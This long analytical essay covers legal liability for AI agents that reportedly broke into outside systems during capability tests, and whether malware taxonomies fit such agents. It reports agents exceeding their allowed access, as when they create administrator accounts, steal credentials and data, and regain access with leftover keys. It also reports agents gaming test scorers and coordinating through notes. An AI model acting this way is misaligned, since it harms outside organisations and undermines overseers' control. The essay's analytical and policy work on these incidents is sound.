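B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a break-in costs its victims $20 million and some precaution would reliably prevent it. With the invented rate of 1 in 10,000, the precaution is worth up to $2,000 for a single agent and up to about $19 million for the batch of 30,000. A developer could therefore be negligent in testing thousands of agents on an ordinary network, even if testing one there would be reasonable.

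Instrumental convergence can help a plaintiff show that P is above zero. A plaintiff could argue that any developer of tenacious agents should have known Omohundro's 2008 warning about a chess robot that breaks into other machines. The developer could answer that Gallow and Thorstad dispute arguments for instrumental convergence, and that even Clark claims to show only an incentive. On balance, the theory is good evidence that a careful developer would have tested for the behaviour before connecting agents to a network, but it is a poor guide to how often the developer should have expected it.

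The incidents give a better idea of the rate, but an incident counts against a developer only if the developer knew or should have known about it.

| When | What happened or came out | Who could have learned from it | What it made foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | An OpenAI agent tried to break into the package server to finish a spreadsheet | OpenAI, from its own transcripts | A blocked agent may attack whatever stands in its way |
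| By about 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI | Agents may reach other organisations |
| 27 June to 5 July | OpenAI traced an alert to the message board and found an unapproved administrator account | OpenAI | Agents in this test may share access and keep it |
| July | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins | Every developer | Models from different companies may attack outsiders during tests |
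| September | The RubyGems and Medicare incidents became public, and the UK AI Security Institute published its findings | Every developer | Agents may do this on harmless research tasks too |

The same company can therefore be more or less to blame for different break-ins. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI had few warnings when agents uploaded their packages to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May. By 18 June, when an agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents on the internet without permission. By 10 July, OpenAI had dealt with an alert, taken a compromised server offline, then restarted the tests, so it would be hard to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was unforeseeable.

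The UK findings come closest to providing a rate. Live Science reports that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, or about 8%. If that rate applied to another developer's tests and the runs were independent, the chance of completing 50 runs without such an action would be about 1.4%. The rate will not carry over exactly, since faults made some of the institute's tasks difficult or impossible. But a developer that has read these findings would struggle to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable.

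The evidence a plaintiff needs depends on whether the behaviour was a subgoal or a habit. If the agent worked out that a break-in would help, the plaintiff can point to the theory of such subgoals and to earlier incidents. If training rewarded similar behaviour, the developer helped create the habit and has the records to prove it. OpenAI found such rewards only when it reviewed its training runs after the attack. A court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have looked sooner.

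California has pressed the foreseeability argument furthest. Its suit of 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public that the state can ask a court to end. Neither claim depends on OpenAI having wanted a break-in. The complaint states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", but also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both statements can be true, just as the haulage company can expect crashes without being able to predict each one. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to describe the attack on Hugging Face as a freak event, although much depends on how many of those incidents happened before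 July and how many OpenAI had noticed.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. If OpenAI missed them, it was at most negligent, but if it saw them and carried on, it may have been reckless, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. According to OpenAI's own account, its incident leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages, but its on-call staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. NPR reports that the company also admitted not monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

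Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. In its defence against LASST, OpenAI has pointed out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its standards. Precautions taken after an attack are good evidence that a company now takes the problem seriously, but they do not show that it took enough care beforehand. They can also suggest that better precautions were available, although US courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later safety measures to prove negligence.

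Every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, both for the company that publishes it and for its competitors. This could discourage companies from publishing. But plaintiffs can usually demand internal records during a lawsuit, so staying silent gives limited protection to a company that already knows about an incident. Requiring all developers to report incidents would further reduce the incentive to stay silent.

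### Defective products and caged tigers

Product liability depends more on the product than on its maker's state of mind. In the United States, a plaintiff typically has to show that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the harm. A common test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. An agent that attacks other companies when it gets stuck would be a good candidate for a design defect, particularly if a different harness or system prompt can greatly reduce this tendency, as OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest.

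Courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes. But product liability generally applies to what a company sells or distributes, and nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI had never released. A product liability claim is therefore much more promising for someone harmed by a commercial agent than for Hugging Face.

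The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has similar limits. It applies to products, explicitly including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can presume a defect that seems likely but is extremely difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, which is close to the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

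However, only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, except for property and data that people use only for work. If an agent deleted a family's photographs while clearing space for its task, the family might have a claim. Hugging Face and the Australian government would not have one.

Strict liability goes further, because it makes people pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution and sold nothing. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. Leaving it unlocked would be negligent, but the comparison may be harsher than he intended, because under the traditional rule in US and English law, a tiger's owner is liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked.

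US law has a comparable rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The rule usually covers only activities that are uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Copied files and stolen passwords do not obviously count as physical harm, although an attack that shut down a hospital could. Reasonable care, such as testing agents on isolated machines, might also remove most of the danger.

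If an AI company argues that no precaution could have stopped its agents, it has a good defense against a negligence claim, but the same argument is a strong reason to treat its tests as abnormally dangerous. Similar reasoning applies to the responsibility gap, because the less a developer can predict or control its agents, the stronger the case for making it pay whether or not it deserves blame.

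### Judging the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that present AI systems have no intentions of the kind people have. They worry that any law that depends on intent will let people escape liability by handing the work to software. They propose judging the people and companies that design and use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, or treating them as having intended the natural consequences of their actions. In their view, a company should not owe less care because it used an AI in place of an employee.

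If OpenAI had given the security puzzles to 700 employees and they had broken into another company to get around the scoring, OpenAI would have a difficult case to defend, though it might object that the attack went far beyond the work it had assigned. An employer in the United States is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, sometimes even when it had forbidden those acts. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the use of AI agents instead of employees should not make OpenAI's case easier to defend.

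Some existing law already supports this approach. Dickinson Wright explains that a leading summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour what its website's chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice. The approach also avoids Judge Hinderaker's question, because a court would ask what the agent's developer should have done, whether the agent adopted a break-in as a subgoal or did it out of habit.

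Treating a developer as having intended everything its agents predictably did is easier to defend in civil cases, where the usual result is payment. Criminal punishment also condemns people, so most serious crimes rightly require a guilty state of mind. In criminal law, this approach would abolish the distinction Congress drew in 1986 between deliberate and careless access. A legislature can make that change, but a court should hesitate to make it alone.

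It is also unclear who is responsible for the agent. In May and June OpenAI filled every role, but usually one company develops the model and another uses it. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Such a term can decide which of the two companies finally pays, but it does not bind a victim who never signed it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could still sue the developer. The term also has no effect when an agent escapes from the developer's own tests, because there is no customer to hold responsible. It may mainly shift the cost to a customer that knows far less than the developer about how the agent's training went.

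### New rules in the United States and Australia

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would close much of the gap that the *Morris* ruling leaves. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main standards. Despite the headline, the bill would make people and companies liable, not agents. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss by hacking.

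The standard for developers concerns what an agent can do, not what it tends to do, so a plaintiff or prosecutor would not need to rely on instrumental convergence. Because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, it could not claim to be unaware that they might have some. The argument would be entirely about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The standard for operators is less clear, because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, and the description applies the word to the agent. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article in which Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That rule would be more sensible, since a court could examine what a person knew. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict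 liability, but a rule about reasonable safeguards is closer to negligence. The bill is severe because it attaches criminal penalties, and Murphy spoke of prison time for the heads of AI companies.

The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it did. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

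Australia has moved faster because an agent entered one of its government's websites. OpenAI says it discovered the Medicare breach only in August. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI emailed a government agency's general address on 10 September, and that the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

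Two inquiries later made recommendations. Parliament had already set up one of them, a committee on AI, in August. On 12 October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The other was a rapid internal government review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government did not release the underlying findings.

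HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. The federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime. Intent would probably still have been an obstacle to prosecution. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to have intended the access and known it was unauthorised, and the agent had only been asked to research public health spending.

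The review therefore recommended considering a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful AI model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the harm, or work out whether the agent was following a subgoal or a habit. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". But to judge which steps were reasonable, a court would still have to ask what the company could have foreseen, so the incidents and the developer's own records would remain central.

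Companies would also have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a rule, and acknowledged that they can now choose whether to notify anyone. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would make it less risky to disclose an incident that a plaintiff might later use to prove foreseeability. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and that the government intends to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027. The new offence is only an option that officials will study, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia for what its agent did in June.

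## Does the division into propagation, persistence and payload still fit?

To find and remove what an intruder left behind, security teams use catalogues that sort attacks into parts such as propagation, persistence and payload. The people who wrote them had worms and human intruders in mind. The labels still work fairly well for describing what an AI agent did, but poorly for predicting what it will do after someone removes one of those parts.

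### What the existing schemes sort

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by five factors: how a worm finds targets, how it travels to them (the carrier), how its code starts running there (activation), what else it does (the payload), and who might release it and why. Persistence has no category of its own. A worm that starts running when the user logs in comes under activation, and code that fetches updates for the worm counts as a payload, called "worm maintenance". The motives range from curiosity to extortion and war. Weaver and colleagues included them because people write worms, and the easiest defence is sometimes to remove their reason for doing so.

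MBCProject's *Malware Behavior Catalog v3.1* (MBC) groups the behaviours of malicious code by objective, and analysts can add the method used. A behaviour can have two objectives. Remote access, for example, comes under both persistence and impact, which covers damage to systems or data. The catalogue also lists small steps, such as opening a network connection, that need not be malicious.

MITRE describes ATT&CK as a model of how adversaries behave at each phase of an attack. Its tactics are an intruder's reasons for acting, and its techniques are the methods the intruder uses. MBCProject based its objectives on these tactics.

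| Scheme | What it sorts | Spreading | Staying | Doing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and colleagues | Worms, and the people who might release them | Target discovery, carrier and activation | No separate category | Payload |
| MBC | What malicious code does | Lateral movement | Persistence | Collection, exfiltration and impact |
| ATT&CK | What intruders do, and their immediate reason | Lateral movement | Persistence | Collection, exfiltration and impact |

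*Inside the Matrix* (Oosthoek and Doerr, 2021) compares the two catalogues, ATT&CK and MBC, by analysing a program that thieves used against Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. It argues that an analyst who has only a file loses information by describing it with ATT&CK, which is meant for whole intrusions. The file could not show how it had got into the bank, for instance. Similarly, when an AI agent breaks into a system, MBC suits a script that the agent leaves behind, while ATT&CK suits the whole break-in. Neither catalogue has a standard place to record whether a person ordered the break-in.

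### An intruder is a closer match than a worm

The Bangladesh bank thieves tried to transfer $951 million. According to Oosthoek and Doerr, they had broken into the bank's network long before and installed remote access tools and keystroke recorders to learn how the bank worked. Their malware also tampered with printed confirmations so that staff would not notice the false transfers. Presumably the thieves cared about these steps only as a way to get the money.

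Persistence and lateral movement are therefore already subgoals for a human intruder, who will often look for another foothold after losing one. An agent that does the same is more like the person operating the malware than like a worm. OpenAI also compares its agents' behaviour in July to coordinated attacks by human groups.

The comparison has limits. An agent's motive is much easier to remove than a worm author's, because OpenAI had given its agents their tasks and could take them away. A developer can also, for example, let the agent report that a task is impossible or change the scoring. These changes help less if training has left the agent with a habit of probing. A new instance also starts with no memory of earlier runs unless a record was saved, whereas a human intruder may remember a way in for years.

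### Why responders still need the labels

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an unapproved account, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings on the package server. They could deal with these without knowing why the agents had put them there, because an unapproved administrator account is dangerous whether a worm, a thief or an agent created it. Responders can still use the heading "persistence" as a reminder of where to look.

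A replacement would also have to be as useful in practice as the current catalogues. Open-source analysis tools such as capa and CAPE label what they find with entries from both MBC and ATT&CK. Dropping those entries because of AI agents would make it harder to compare reports about ordinary malware.

Defenders of the scheme can add that origin was never part of the definition of persistence. This is truer of the function than of the wording. MBCProject's definition reads, "Malware aims to remain on a system." When a person wrote the program, "aims" is shorthand for what the author designed it to do. When an agent created the account, using the same word attributes a goal to the agent, which may be wrong. The accounts of 26 June provided lasting access even if no agent wanted the access to last. It is safer to use "persistence" only to mean that access lasted, and to treat the reason as a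 separate question.

### Parts that come back

Worm authors can often write, test and replace the parts of a worm separately. Weaver and colleagues treat the carrier, activation and payload as independent. They point out that a worm with a bug in its payload can still spread, and that Slapper was made by inserting a new exploit into an earlier worm, Scalper.

*Strategies of Computer Worms*, a chapter from Peter Szor's 2005 textbook, lists a target locator and an infection propagator as essential parts of a worm. Optional parts include a payload and a life-cycle manager, which controls how long the worm runs. Welchia's life-cycle manager shut the worm down in early 2004. People also patched other authors' worms to give them "endless" life. Slammer, a very small worm, seems to have combined both essential parts in a single function call, but the locator still generated random addresses and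 the propagator sent the worm to them.

An agent has no spreading routine that someone could remove in this way. When a blocked task gives it a reason to look for access, that same reason can lead it to create an account, share a password or leave a note. It can also try again after a clean-up. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July, it took the shared password away from new runs and blocked the routes that agents had exploited. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, but agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started only about three hours earlier.

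Agents do not always regain access after losing it. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one remaining agent noticed that a token had expired, considered making a new one, and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its line of attack no longer worked. But by then the agents that had coordinated the attack were no longer running, and Hugging Face's servers had yielded little information about the scorer, so this is weak evidence that revoking passwords two days earlier would have stopped the agents.

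After responders clean every infected machine, a worm can spread again only if someone releases it again or its author releases a new version. When OpenAI cleaned the package server, it left the model and the impossible tasks in place, and OpenAI itself then restarted the test.

### Eight acts and their labels

The table applies the labels to eight things OpenAI's agents did between June and July. The accounts date from an earlier run, and OpenAI says the substituted software and the leftover key played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

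| What agents did | Component label | What it was for | What blocking it would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created two administrator accounts on the package server (26 June) | Persistence | Probably getting further with a test | Little by itself, because the flaw that gave agents administrator powers was still open |
| Passed notes to an agent with the same task (9 July) | No clear label | Letting the second agent continue the research | The second agent would have had to repeat some of the work |
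| Substituted their own software for a trusted package (from 9 July) | Propagation, persistence or payload | Running code on a target program to complete a task | Agents would have lost one possible route to a pass |
| Posted 14 Hugging Face user credentials to the board (10 July) | Propagation of access | Reaching data that might explain the scorer | Agents would have needed other credentials |
| Ran a control script on Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | Payload for Weaver and colleagues, command and control in MBC | Sending commands to many servers | Agents would have had to repeat the exploit or find another channel |
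| Moved from one server into several clusters (11–12 July) | Propagation | Mostly looking for information about the scorer | Hugging Face would have lost less data, but the tests would have been just as hard |
| Downloaded a 731 MB private benchmark file (12 July) | Payload | Probably finding solutions or clues | The file would have stayed private, but agents could have looked elsewhere |
| Made new administrator credentials from leftover key material (19 July) | Persistence | Regaining control of the package server, for reasons that are unclear | Agents would have needed another way to become administrators |

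Blocking any of these acts would have been worthwhile, especially for Hugging Face, but in most cases the agents would still have had the same reason to look for another way.

Some of the acts could fit more than one of the three components. The control script checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there, so it was a tool for moving further as well as for stealing data. The substituted software could count as all three, because it put the agents' code where another system might pick it up, stayed in the server's cache, and would have completed the agent's task if the right target had loaded it. OpenAI found no evidence that any system loaded it.

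"Payload" is the most awkward label. In ordinary malware, the theft of a private file would clearly be the payload, but for these agents it was another means of passing the test. Defining the payload as whatever achieves the final goal makes it a test answer, which did no direct harm to Hugging Face, while defining it as the harmful part makes it something the agents did along the way. Analysts can avoid the problem by writing "data theft" and recording the goal in a separate field.

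Removing the goal also affects malware and agents differently. Weaver and colleagues found that most worms spread without a working payload. An agent that spreads only to finish a task has no reason to keep spreading once the task is removed.

### Access without an implant, knowledge without a copy

It is hard to say whether the leftover key of 19 July counts as persistence. No agent had kept a program running on the server, and the agents that regained access were not the ones that had first gained it.

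Access still lasted, because the key kept working after the first group of runs ended. "Persistence" therefore correctly describes the access, but not any agent or program. A search for hidden programs could have found nothing and left the server just as exposed, so responders would have had to replace the key.

Ordinary malware can also leave access that someone else uses. Code Red II infected web servers and opened a back door that anyone with a browser could use. Weaver and colleagues mention websites that used this back door to switch off the vulnerable software. The people running these sites had not released the worm and wanted to stop it. Anyone recording persistence should therefore note what lasted and who could use it, rather than assume that an intruder stayed.

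It is hard to say whether the notes that the agent PHASEONE10841 left for its successor count as propagation. The successor gained knowledge from them that made it more effective, and it concluded that it did not need to inspect one piece of source code again. But OpenAI had started both instances, neither had copied the other's weights, and the successor had its goal before it saw the notes.

This counts as propagation only if the label covers information as well as software. That broader meaning helps us understand the message board, which carried at least 5,855 files in over a million pieces. But if every shared document counted, so would ordinary teamwork. A sensible limit would be to count information only when it crosses a boundary that should have kept the agents apart, and to record separately whether it gave them access, a tool or just an idea.

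### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to keep the component label and add fields for origin and purpose. An entry for the accounts of 26 June might read "persistence", with "no human order; subgoal or habit" as the origin and "probably progress on a test" as the purpose. Analysts would need to state their confidence and be able to enter "unknown", since a victim usually cannot see the agent's instructions. MBCProject has already extended STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, to include its own objectives and methods. Adding the fields should therefore be technically possible, but finding the evidence to fill them in would be much harder.

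Another way to fix the division is to classify spreading by what moves. Air and colleagues divide copying an agent into copying its weights, its harness and its prompts. They distinguish this from a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, in which a prompt spread through AI applications without the models copying themselves. Tools, notes and credentials can also move separately.

| What moves | Example | What clean-up requires |
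|---|---|---|
| Weights, harness and prompt | The working copies in Palisade's test | Finding and disabling every copy |
| A prompt alone | The prompt worm of 2024 | Removing the text from every application that stores it |
| A tool | The method for faking tool calls that agents shared on the board | Deleting it and closing the weakness it uses |
| Notes | PHASEONE10841's research | Deleting them, and stopping or resetting the agents that have read them |
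| Credentials | The 14 credentials from Hugging Face users | Replacing them |

This classification would keep readers of a report of "self-replication" from thinking that a model's weights had escaped when only a password had moved. It would also help with detection. The main model in Palisade's test had about 119 gigabytes of weights, while a password is a short piece of text, so an alarm for large transfers could catch the weights but miss the password. However, the classification does not explain why anything moved.

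For prediction, the most important change is to measure tendency as well as capability. Air and colleagues separate whether a system tries to copy itself from whether it can succeed if it tries. RepliBench, a 2025 test by Black and colleagues, measures only whether it can succeed, using tasks that cover obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing them on other machines and persisting there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. These results are weak evidence of how often the model would try unasked.

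If each run has at most one attempt, the expected number of successful incidents is:

n × p × c

Here n is the number of runs, p is the probability that an agent tries, and c is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a company runs 10,000 agents, 1% of them try to break out, and 20% of those attempts work, it should expect 20 successful break-outs. If a more capable model raises the success rate to 60%, the expected number rises to 60. If a different harness then makes attempts a hundred times rarer, it falls to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI reported a drop of that size when it tried a product's harness and system prompt.

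A worm with spreading code normally runs it, so its p is close to 1, but an agent's p can change with the task, the instructions and the other agents around it. In July, most of the agents active on the board joined the attack only after another agent had shown that it could work. Testing agents in isolation would have missed that effect, so tests also need to include groups of agents.

OpenAI is developing a different kind of scheme that sorts incidents by the limit an agent crossed. Its planned triggers for raising an alarm include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The coordination trigger would cover notes passed between instances, which the component scheme handles badly. Responders could not use OpenAI's scheme to work out what to delete, so they would still need the propagation,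 persistence and payload labels.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue applies the ATT&CK approach to attacks on AI systems. It is a natural place to add AI agents, although it usually covers adversaries who attack or misuse an AI system. Many of its techniques could still describe an agent's actions, but when the AI is the intruder and no person is directing it, the incident record also needs the fields for origin and purpose.

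### Where the old scheme is good enough

The division is still mostly good enough for detection. Defenders can look for unexpected accounts, movement between machines and stolen data, whatever the cause. They should rely less on fixed sequences of steps, because Palisade's agents transferred weights in several ways and set up each copy differently. Weight transfers are also routine at companies that work with AI. Developers can also monitor their agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

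The three labels provide a necessary but incomplete checklist for removal. On 20 July OpenAI removed accounts and message-board repositories and blocked ExploitGym from running at all. It later removed the package server from that research environment. Blocking ExploitGym addressed the agents' reason for looking for access, and removing the package server addressed one of their main ways of getting it. With a worm, responders could usually have stopped after cleaning the machines and fixing the flaw.

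The three-part division is much less useful for prediction. Investigators who know that an agent created an account can't tell from that alone whether it will create another. They also need to know what the agent was trying to achieve, whether the obstacle it faced is still there, and whether training has made the behaviour a habit. Listing the components of past attacks can still help them guess which methods an agent might use.

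Risk assessment needs to consider both what agents can do and how likely they are to do it, but company rules have concentrated on capability. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for stricter safeguards, but had dropped it from the relevant thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Even under the earlier rules, companies might have missed the danger in July, because nobody has reported that the agents copied their weights. A better test would have given groups of agents impossible tasks and counted how often they tried to break into other systems.
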